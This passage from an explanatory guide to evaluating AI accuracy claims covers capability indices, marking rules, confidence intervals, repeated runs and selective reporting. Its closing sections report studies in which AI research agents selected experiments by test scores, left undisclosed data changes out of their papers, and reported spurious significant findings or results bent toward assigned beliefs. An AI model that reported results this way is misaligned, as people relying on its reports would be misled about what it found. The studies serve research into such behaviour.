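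Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. In a plain average, ARC-AGI would account for most of the gap between two such models only because its scores rise more steeply, and a common scale corrects for this.

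Developers also use the index. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the index's trend alongside the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Anthropic also has its own internal version of the index. In April, a day after the date on its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) changed the card's wording to distinguish that version from the public one. The distinction matters because index values depend on which scores went into the fit. Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added, even if its own scores haven't changed.

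The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues say it can't, and that they chose it for simplicity. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained 71 percent of the variation on average, but this is a generous test because the same scores were used for fitting. Lin and Lin ran a stricter test. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks, then checked whether a similar single scale ranked models correctly on them. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. For a simple average of standardised scores, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.83, so much of the benefit comes from making the scores comparable,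 and the curves add a little more.

The fit also treats missing scores as if they were missing for reasons unrelated to the results, although developers may publish mainly the scores that make their models look good. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting independent leaderboards. The fit also treats scores from different sources as comparable, but many of the outside results came from different set-ups. Overlap between benchmarks remains a problem too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, just as splitting the invoices raised the vendor's equal average.

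None of this helps with the example claim, because no other system has been run on the vendor's four test sets. The assistant's 64.3 percent on foreign-language papers could mean that it is bad at languages or that the papers are unusually hard, and no calculation can show which without a second system's score. If the vendor ran one or two well-known models on the same 2,000 documents, readers could begin to tell. Even then, the property company couldn't use a scale of this kind to predict how many of its contracts the assistant will misread, because the scale only ranks systems.

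### Scores made under different marking rules

All these methods assume that the percentages being combined are comparable. Suppose the vendor marked an invoice as right if the assistant read the total correctly, but marked a contract as right only if all twelve of its key details were correct. An assistant that got each detail right 98.6 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all twelve right on about 84 percent of contracts. The gap between 98.0 percent on invoices and 84.1 percent on contracts could then come entirely from the marking rules, and the average would mix accuracy on a single detail with accuracy on twelve details at once.

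Such mixtures occur in published benchmarks. For rating the severity of vulnerabilities, CTI-Bench reports an average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better. For identifying attackers, CTI-Bench has both a strict rule and the lenient one mentioned earlier, while AthenaBench has only a strict rule. A model's score for identifying attackers varied by up to 70 points depending on which of these rules and tasks produced it, and the median difference was 33.5 points.

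Averaging such scores can give a misleading result, as it does for Gemma-4. On one CTI-Bench task it got the 100 percent described in the previous section, based on two readable answers. On SecEval it got 9.5 percent, partly because it often chose one option where the question required several, and SecEval gives no credit for partly correct answers. The average of the two is 54.8 percent. Under the audit's standardised procedure, the scores were 70.9 and 78.3 percent, which average 74.6. The original average was therefore about 20 points too low, even though the CTI-Bench score was far too high.

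Some tests are easier to guess on than others, which causes a milder version of the problem. Random guessing earns about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options and almost nothing on a test with written answers, so a score of 40 percent is much less impressive on the multiple-choice test. Testers can rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100, which turns the multiple-choice score of 40 into 20.

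Rescaling can't fix a difference in what counts as correct. To fix that, the vendor has to mark all the stored responses again under one rule, such as scoring each document on the share of its details that the assistant read correctly. If the vendor no longer has the responses, it should report each score separately with its marking rule and leave out the average.

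## How much the figure could vary by chance

Every average in the previous section takes the vendor's counts as given. If the vendor had picked a different 2,000 documents, or run the same ones through the assistant again, the counts would have been slightly different, and so would the 95.0 percent. Nobody can tell from one result whether the vendor was lucky, but a reviewer can work out how much chance could have changed the figure.

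### Two sources of chance

Testers use only some of the items they could have used, and the batch they draw may be easier or harder than usual. The system then answers each item, and on some items it would be right one day and wrong the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Expressed as variances, which are average squared distances from the mean, they add up:

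total variance = variance between items + variance within items.

The variance between items is large if the assistant nearly always reads some documents correctly and nearly always misreads others. If it instead has about a 50% chance of reading any given document correctly, the variance within items is large.

For benchmark accuracy, only the variation in answers matters, and a vendor could remove nearly all of it by running the same test sets many times and averaging the results. For generalized accuracy, the choice of documents matters too, and rerunning the test doesn't reduce the variation it causes. Buyers will use the assistant on their own documents, so they nearly always need the margin of error for generalized accuracy.

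Evaluators sometimes run a model several times on the same questions and report the spread of the scores as the margin of error. This misses the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52, and both always give the same answer to the same question. However often the testers rerun them, the scores will be 50 and 52, with no spread. Yet a different hundred questions would typically change either score by about five, so the lead of two is little evidence that one model is better.

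### The standard error and the Wilson interval

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one. For n independent items, each answered once, with a measured accuracy of p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the example claim, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,900) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured figure, here from 94.0 to 96.0 percent. The interval allows for both sources of chance because every answer in the calculation comes from a different document.

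This simple interval is unreliable when there are few items or the accuracy is close to 100 percent. For 19 right out of 20, it runs from 85.4 to 104.6 percent. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100 percent. An assistant with a true accuracy of 95 percent would get all 20 right about 36 percent of the time, so the interval would exclude the true accuracy in more than a third of such tests instead of the intended one in twenty.

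The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by working out a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 80 percent, the standard error on 20 items would be 8.9 points. A measured 95 percent would be 1.7 standard errors away, so 80 stays in the interval. If it were 75 percent, the measured figure would be 2.1 standard errors away, so 75 is out. Solving for the two values exactly 1.96 standard errors away gives

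(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The same 95 percent then means quite different things at different sizes:

| Correct | Items | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 | 20 | 76.4 to 99.1% |
| 190 | 200 | 91.0 to 97.3% |
| 1,900 | 2,000 | 94.0 to 95.9% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many items. For the example claim's 1,805 out of 1,900, the interval is 93.9 to 95.9 percent, which looks reassuring. The intervals for the separate document types are much less so:

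| Document type | Correct / scored | Accuracy | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoices | 1,529 / 1,560 | 98.0% | 97.2 to 98.6% |
| Contracts | 227 / 270 | 84.1% | 79.2 to 88.0% |
| Handwritten forms | 40 / 56 | 71.4% | 58.5 to 81.6% |
| Foreign-language papers | 9 / 14 | 64.3% | 38.8 to 83.7% |

The pooled figure is precise because the vendor tested many invoices. The results on foreign-language papers are consistent with the assistant failing most of the time, but also with it doing about as well as it does on contracts. This uncertainty carries over to the equal average of 79.5 percent, which has a standard error of 3.6 points, about seven times that of the pooled figure.

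A confidence interval allows only for chance. The hand-marked sample described earlier put the assistant's accuracy at 91.7 percent, well below the 93.9 to 95.9 range, which was too high because the grader had accepted wrong answers. Testing another 10,000 documents with the same grader would narrow the range around the wrong value. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly says of comparisons between systems that if AI graders differ in which systems they favour, extra items do not reduce the resulting error and only extra graders do.

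### Why repeats are not new items

Suppose the vendor had only 200 documents and put each one through the assistant ten times, and the assistant got 1,900 of the 2,000 answers right. The last row of the first table wouldn't apply, because the ten answers for the same document tend to be right or wrong together. If a smudge makes a total illegible, the assistant will probably misread it on most of the ten attempts.

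The number of independent items that such a test is worth is its effective sample size. For n items with m answers each,

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between two answers to the same item, also called the intraclass correlation. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the formula for repeated attempts at coding tasks. With 200 documents and ten answers each, it becomes 2,000 / (1 + 9r). If r is 0, the answers are independent and count as 2,000 documents. If r is 1, all ten answers to a document are always the same and the vendor really has 200. An r of 0.5 gives about 364, and the interval for 95 percent is then roughly 92.3 to 96.8.

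Further repeats over the same 200 documents would add little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of n/r, which is 400 in this example, and ten runs already give 364.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured r for several of that year's AI agents, mostly by asking each question 64 times. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. If r were in the GAIA range, the vendor's 2,000 answers would be as informative as one answer on each of about 250 to 535 documents.

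AI graders are often even more consistent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge the same answers ten times each. On a set where about half the answers were right, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A vendor that marks each response ten times with one AI grader therefore learns little more than it would by marking each response once.

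Counting repeats as new items is an easy mistake. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' own paper does this by dividing by the total number of attempts, although a later one handles repeats correctly. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures the effect in simulated tests with 99 problems and five runs. Wilson intervals calculated from all 495 answers contained the generalized accuracy only 60 to 72 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent, so they were far too narrow to forecast accuracy on similar problems. They contained the benchmark accuracy nearly 100 percent of the time, so they were wider than necessary for describing accuracy on the 99 problems themselves.

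Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Fable 5.1's score of 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which comes from 66 tasks attempted 15 times each. The simple formula gives 1.6 points if all 990 attempts count as separate items. That is adequate, and if anything too large, for a statement about those 66 tasks. But if r is 0.5, the 990 attempts give only as much information as about 124 separate tasks, and the standard error for command-line work of the same kind is about 4.5 points.

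### Related items

Different items can also be related, as when a reading test has several questions about one passage. Most advice on handling this for language models goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applied a method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. For each group of related items, the tester adds up how far the marks are above or below the overall accuracy. Marks that rise and fall together produce large group totals, while unrelated marks mostly cancel out. Then

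clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) / n.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the test.

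Pooling can make the problem worse. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, compares Wilson intervals with intervals that account for trials sharing a prompt and a game. The second kind was a median of 4.1 times as wide for individual models and 7.6 times as wide for the estimate pooled over all the models.

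In the example claim, the groups might be suppliers. If the 1,560 scored invoices came from 78 suppliers with 20 invoices each, and r between invoices from the same supplier were 0.2, the sample would provide only as much information as 325 independent invoices. The interval for invoices would widen from 97.2–98.6 percent to about 95.8–99.1 percent. A reviewer can check for this correlation if the item-level record names the supplier, and should ask for the number of suppliers if it doesn't.

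### The dispute over small tests

Miller recommended the simple interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests of advanced abilities are too small to rely on this theorem. A mathematics competition, for example, may have only 15 problems. They simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 items and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The simple 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer.

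A popular alternative, the bootstrap, has the same weakness. It repeatedly redraws items from the test and records how much the accuracy changes. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69 percent of the time at 15 items and 91 percent at 100, while Wilson intervals stayed near 95 percent throughout. On real evaluation data, the bootstrap did better, with 86 percent at 15 items, but this was still below 95 percent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the simple and bootstrap intervals are least reliable at high proportions such as 95 percent, where vendors' claims tend to be.

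Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives 76.2 to 98.8 percent, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

For a single accuracy figure, a reviewer may as well always use the Wilson interval, since it is as good as the simple interval on large tests and better on small ones. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple interval works on large tests, and for the example claim the two intervals differ by only a tenth of a percentage point at each end. But for the 14 foreign-language papers, the simple interval goes up to 89.4 percent and the Wilson interval to 83.7 percent.

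Intervals are harder to calculate when test items are related. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and the Wilson interval does not account for groups. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals with close to 95 percent coverage at every test size. If a vendor's documents come from a handful of customers, a reviewer should probably ask a statistician to fit such a model, or treat the interval's width as a minimum.

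### Mixed models

In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues instead fit a single statistical model, a generalized linear mixed model, to the answers of many AI systems at once. It resembles the common scale in the previous section, except that each item has its own difficulty, not just each benchmark. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as fixed but the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of items. After estimating how widely difficulties vary in that population, they can calculate the accuracy a system would have across all of it, which is the generalized accuracy.

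Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). In NIST's summary of the results, the accuracy estimates were close to those from plain averaging, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. Plain averaging with the simple standard error still gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because they included uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant to that measure.

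The models also separate the two sources of chance. A group of the systems averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The systems answered a given table question more consistently than a given logic question, but their accuracy varied more across the table questions. Two vendors could report the same 83 percent for these different reasons, and rerunning the test would give much more information about the logic score than about the table score.

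Mixed models require more assumptions. Statisticians who use them usually assume that difficulties follow a bell curve, and the example claim would violate that badly because it covers a large group of easy invoices and a small group of hard forms and papers. The statistician would at least have to add document type to the model. NIST points out that the method provides some ways of checking its assumptions, and that the estimated difficulties can expose faulty questions. With only one assistant and one answer per document, however, the statistician can't tell a hard document from an unlucky answer. Mixed models are therefore more useful to an organisation that tests many systems than to a buyer with one vendor's results.

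### Ten runs of the same agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the best measurement of how much a score changes from run to run. It covers three open models, each tested with two agent programs and at two temperature settings. Each of these twelve configurations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9 percent with one of the programs, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4 to 26.4 percent.

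Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, although in theory it should make a model give the same output every time. The software that runs a model rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how it groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which word the model produces. In one case, two runs on the same task matched for the first 93 tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces). One run then went straight to one file, and the other searched the whole directory. The first put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

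Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because that changes the system under test. Lowering it can also turn variation within questions into variation between them. A model that normally gets a question right 60 percent of the time may get it right every time at temperature 0, and it may always miss a question it normally gets right 40 percent of the time.

The results give a rough value for r, although the three models are much weaker than today's best and scores have less room to vary as they approach 100 percent. One configuration averaged 34.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With 500 tasks, this puts about half of the total variance within tasks, so r was about 0.5. If the same held for the document assistant, running the 1,900 documents again would typically move the 95.0 percent by about a third of a point. The choice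 of documents would contribute another third of a point or so. The variances from these two sources add up to give the half-point standard error.

Repeated attempts also allow testers to report two other numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a system attempts an item m times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that item are

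pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The tester then averages over all items. For a document that the assistant read correctly in 7 of 10 attempts, pass@5 is 100 percent, since any five of the attempts include at least two successes. Pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3 percent.

For the configuration that solved 34.4 percent of tasks in one attempt, pass@5 was 52.9 percent and pass^5 was 15.5 percent. If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4 percent chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 would have been 88 percent and pass^5 about half a percent. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

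Counting the best of five attempts can therefore raise a score by 18.5 points with no change in the system. This can be legitimate on a software task, where the user may have tests that show which attempt worked, but a clerk with five different readings of an invoice total has no such test. A reviewer should check that a vendor's 95 percent is for one attempt, and ask for pass^k as well if the buyer needs the same document to get the same reading every time.

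### How many items and runs to require

The number of items needed depends on how precisely the buyer has to know the accuracy. If the buyer only needs to rule out an accuracy below 90 percent, a measured 95 percent on about 140 independent items is enough. A margin of about 3 points either way requires around 200 items, and a margin of 1 point requires around 1,800.

These numbers apply separately to each document type the buyer cares about. A reasonable minimum would be 200 independent documents of each of the four types. That total of 800 is less than half of what the vendor tested, but a buyer would learn far more from it about handwritten forms and foreign-language papers. If accuracy on foreign-language papers is near 64 percent, a sample of 200 still leaves a margin of error of almost 7 points, so a buyer with many such papers should ask for more.

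If the vendor has a fixed budget, new documents are a better use of it than repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues show this with the formula

variance of the score = (variance between items) / n + (variance within items) / nm.

When the total number of answers, nm, is fixed, using more documents shrinks the first term and leaves the last term unchanged. With r at 0.5 and an accuracy of 95 percent, the standard error is 0.5 points for 2,000 documents read once and 1.1 points for 200 documents read ten times.

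Some repetition is still necessary, because a single run can't show how consistent the assistant is and may fall on a day when a fault at the hosting company affects every answer. A sensible requirement would be three complete runs on different days, with the vendor reporting the average of all three rather than the best. Three total scores are far too few to measure the variation between runs, but the item-level record solves this because each document's results can be compared across runs. In one of Wang's examples, with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of the noise from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the individual answers.

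### Why two systems should be compared item by item

Differences between systems are usually smaller than the margins of error on their scores, so comparing them takes more care than interpreting a single score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test in which one set-up of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with much of the lead coming from a single task. After three more runs of each set-up, the lead was 0.0035 and the two were level on that task. The test had only five tasks, but many published leads also come from one run per system.

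Suppose the vendor releases a new version of its assistant and tests it on the same 1,900 documents. The old version read 1,805 correctly (95.0 percent) and the new one reads 1,824 (96.0 percent). If a reviewer treats these as two unrelated tests, the standard error of the difference is 0.67 points. The interval for the improvement then runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points, so there may have been no improvement at all. But both versions read the same documents, and the item-level records might show this:

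| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old version right** | 1,794 | 11 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 65 |

The two versions agree on 1,859 documents, so only the 41 on which they differ help show which is better. The new version was right on 30 of those. If the versions were equally good, each of the 41 would be a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than half a percent of the time. The interval for the improvement is now 0.3 to 1.7 points. The new version is almost certainly better on documents like these, although the two separate scores were not enough to establish that.

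This is McNemar's test, from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use it to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. For two versions that are each right about half the time and differ on 10 percent of items, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the margin of error by a factor of about 2.2. Using the pairing, they could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points across a large collection of benchmarks.

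Repeated runs help more when comparing two systems than when scoring one. Hard documents tend to be hard for both systems, so pairing their scores on each document cancels out much of the variation between documents. Most of what remains is variation in the answers, which averaging over repeated runs reduces. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

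The tester should work out the necessary number of items before running the comparison. Miller gives a general formula, which for a paired comparison of right-or-wrong marks comes to approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²,

where d is the share of items on which the systems differ and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many items, the test will detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. For the two versions of the assistant, d is about 2 percent, so detecting a one-point difference takes about 1,700 documents. The vendor has just about enough. If it had tested the new version on 200 documents, a result of "no significant difference" would have meant almost nothing.

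If a rival vendor refuses to release its item-level record, a reader can use Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on comparisons of a very large number of model pairs. When two models with similar scores each answer the same questions once, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. For two assistants near 95 percent on the same 1,900 documents, that is half a point, so a reader should ignore a lead of less than about one point. If the rival used different documents, that threshold rises to at least 1.4 points, and even a larger lead may only mean that the rival's documents were easier.

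## Selective reporting by developers and by AI agents

All these margins of error assume that the vendor would have published its result whatever it was. If it ran the tests 20 times and published only the best run, 95.0 percent would be too high even if the testers had counted every document and marked it correctly. Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish after seeing them, and it doesn't require dishonesty. An engineer who gets a low score may suspect the prompt, change it and try again, but has little reason to look for a fault after a high score.

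### What the best run adds

Suppose a system's scores follow a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of σ between runs. The best of k runs will beat that average by, on average,

expected gain = σ × mₖ, where mₖ = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. The formula averages all possible scores x, weighting each by the chance that one run lands there while the other k − 1 land below. The multiplier mₖ is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20.

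| Runs | Gain if σ is 1.5 points | Average behind a best run of 95.0 | Gain if σ is 0.34 points | Average behind a best run of 95.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.8 | 94.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 93.3 | 0.4 | 94.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 92.7 | 0.5 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 92.2 | 0.6 | 94.4 |

The 1.5 points is the run-to-run variation of one coding agent in the previous section. With that much variation, if a system averages 92.2 percent, the best of 20 runs will typically score about 95.0 percent. If the developer reports only that run, customers would expect 50 errors per thousand documents but see 78.

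If the vendor in the example kept rerunning the same 1,900 documents, the standard deviation between runs would be roughly the smaller figure, 0.34 points. Choosing the best of 20 runs would then add little more than half a point, so this selection can't explain much of the 95.0. Selection matters far more on small tests. For the 56 handwritten forms alone, the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.3 points, and the best of 20 runs would beat the average by about eight points.

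The vendor could gain more by choosing the best run separately for each document type, which would be easy because its claim combines four runs, one per type. If it ran all 1,900 documents five times, keeping the best complete run would add about seven correct answers, while keeping the best run for each type would add about 14. The second total would combine results that never occurred together.

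A vendor can also select results by rerunning the test until the score is high enough. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a system that averages 94 percent has about a one in four chance of reaching 95 on any run, so the vendor would need about four runs on average. A system that averages 92.2 percent would need about 32. A vendor that stops when it first reaches 95 can truthfully describe that score as its latest result.

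### Choosing prompts, test sets and ways of counting

A vendor that changes something between runs has more results to choose from. Four prompts, three ways of extracting the answer and two treatments of unscored documents give 24 possible headline figures from one test set. Because these figures are closely related, picking the highest gains less from luck than picking the highest of 24 independent runs would. But some of the choices raise the score regardless of luck. In the example claim, leaving out the unscored documents adds nearly five points.

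The vendor could also raise its accuracy figure without relying on luck by choosing which test sets to report. If it had dropped the handwritten forms and foreign-language papers, it could have reported 1,756 out of 1,830, or 96.0 percent. With invoices alone, it could have reported 98.0 percent. The vendor can also decide what counts as correct after seeing the results. If it marked each invoice separately on the total, the date and the supplier's name, it could report the highest of the three scores as the assistant's accuracy.

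Combining several attempts at each document can raise the figure much further. Suppose an assistant has a 63 percent chance of reading any document correctly on each attempt, and its errors on different attempts are independent. If the vendor counts a document as correct when at least one of three attempts is right, a measure called pass@3, the assistant scores about 95 percent. An assistant with an 81 percent chance on each attempt would score about the same with a majority vote over five attempts. Real assistants tend to repeat their errors, so they gain less. Unlike pass@3, a majority vote doesn't require knowing which attempt was right. The vendor can fairly report the majority-vote score if the product takes the same vote on customers' documents, which costs about five times as much as a single attempt.

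### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers choosing their best result comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The version on the public leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one available through the model's public interface.

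In the study's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised a model's rating by about 100 points. This is a large gain, since a 100-point lead on a standard chess-style scale means winning about 64 percent of contests. Part of such a gain may not be luck, because the private versions may be different models and one may be better than the others. Singh and colleagues also submitted their own private versions to the live site. From the simulations and experiments, they concluded that developers could systematically inflate their ratings by choosing versions this way.

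Private testing also gives a developer useful data, since each contest supplies a real user's prompt and a vote. Google and OpenAI had each received an estimated 19 to 20 percent of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received about 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A developer that tests often can therefore select a lucky version and also train later versions to suit the test.

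The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few contests. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its release. Their main recommendation is that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, which would let readers see whether a model was the best of two or the best of 27. Their second is a public limit on how many versions a developer may test at once, for example three.

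### When an AI agent chooses what to report

With Chatbot Arena, researchers at least had outside records to examine. But a vendor may now give an AI agent the test documents, ask it to evaluate the assistant, and receive a finished report without anyone monitoring how many runs the agent made.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task and produce a complete paper. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a program must learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", that determines which strings to accept.

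Both systems use an internal scoring step to choose which of their experiments go into the paper. To test how that step chooses, the researchers took five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The swap should not have affected the choice, because validation data is for choosing between versions of a program, while test data is for measuring the chosen version once, at the end. But both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the other results were weak. The score in the finished paper is therefore the best of several on the test data, and it overstates accuracy for the same reason a vendor's best run does.

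The study also looked for other kinds of misconduct, but found that neither system used the test data while training its programs or deliberately reported only the more flattering of two measures. Some choices of test sets were careless rather than self-serving, as when Agent Laboratory took the first four of the 20 listed in 82.4 percent of the runs in which it made a selection. The AI Scientist v2 looked more opportunistic, since easy test sets made up 18.0 percent of its choices when it had no published scores and 47.1 percent when it could see the best previous score on each.

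Luo and colleagues found undisclosed changes to the data. In one set of runs, they deliberately mislabelled 30 percent of the test items, so even a perfect program should score about 70 percent. Agent Laboratory reported 71.0 percent in one of these runs, after using only part of the test set. In another run, it created its own artificial data. Neither run's paper mentioned the change. The extra point in the first case could easily be chance, but a reader of the paper could not have known which items the score covered.

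Both systems ran on language models that are now well out of date. But they favor high test scores because their scoring step has access to the test results, so the same software might well do the same with a stronger model. A reviewer should ask whether the person or software that selected the reported runs had access to their scores.

### Agents that look for a finding

In studies from 2026, researchers gave more recent models a data file and a question, and examined which analysis the models reported. These agents tested hypotheses rather than measuring accuracy, but an agent that summarises test runs makes similar choices, such as which items to exclude and which measure to put first.

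*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested four leading agents on simulated data that contained no real effects. A result is usually called statistically significant if its p-value, the chance of getting a result at least that strong when there is no effect, is 5 percent or less. An analyst who chose one analysis before seeing the data would report a significant result about 5 percent of the time. When asked for one compelling and defensible finding, the agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54 percent, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88 percent.

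The agents sometimes corrected their results for the number of analyses they had tried. This did not solve the problem, because which analyses they corrected for depended on what they had already seen in the data. Agents' statements about their own restraint were also a poor guide to how they chose analyses. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search on data about immigration and support for welfare, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage.

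To measure selective reporting by AI agents, Gunsilius and colleagues reset each agent and ran it again on random parts of the data. They calculate a ratio, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks favourable, divided by how often it chooses that analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio corrects for the selection. With a ratio of 2, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5 percent. It requires many runs and an agent that chooses analyses in a consistent way. It also doesn't account for a person who keeps rewriting the prompt until the agent returns a result they like.

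Other research found agents less susceptible to prompting. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford, February 2026) covered 640 sessions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises that report and a similar one as showing that agents inflated their estimates when a prompt explicitly pushed them to, but that ordinary or slanted wording changed the results only modestly. These findings are compatible with the much higher rates above if selective reporting depends mainly on what the agent is asked to produce. Someone who asks for one compelling finding is asking the agent to select, even if the prompt contains nothing improper.

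Miao and colleagues found that telling AI agents they held a particular belief could be enough to shift the results they reported. For each of four disputed questions, the researchers assigned agents opposite views and asked them all to analyse the same data rigorously. The questions included whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. The two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged as each side followed up different leads, and the gap widened again when the agents chose which model to report. On the immigration question, agents on opposite sides tended to report effects in opposite directions. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

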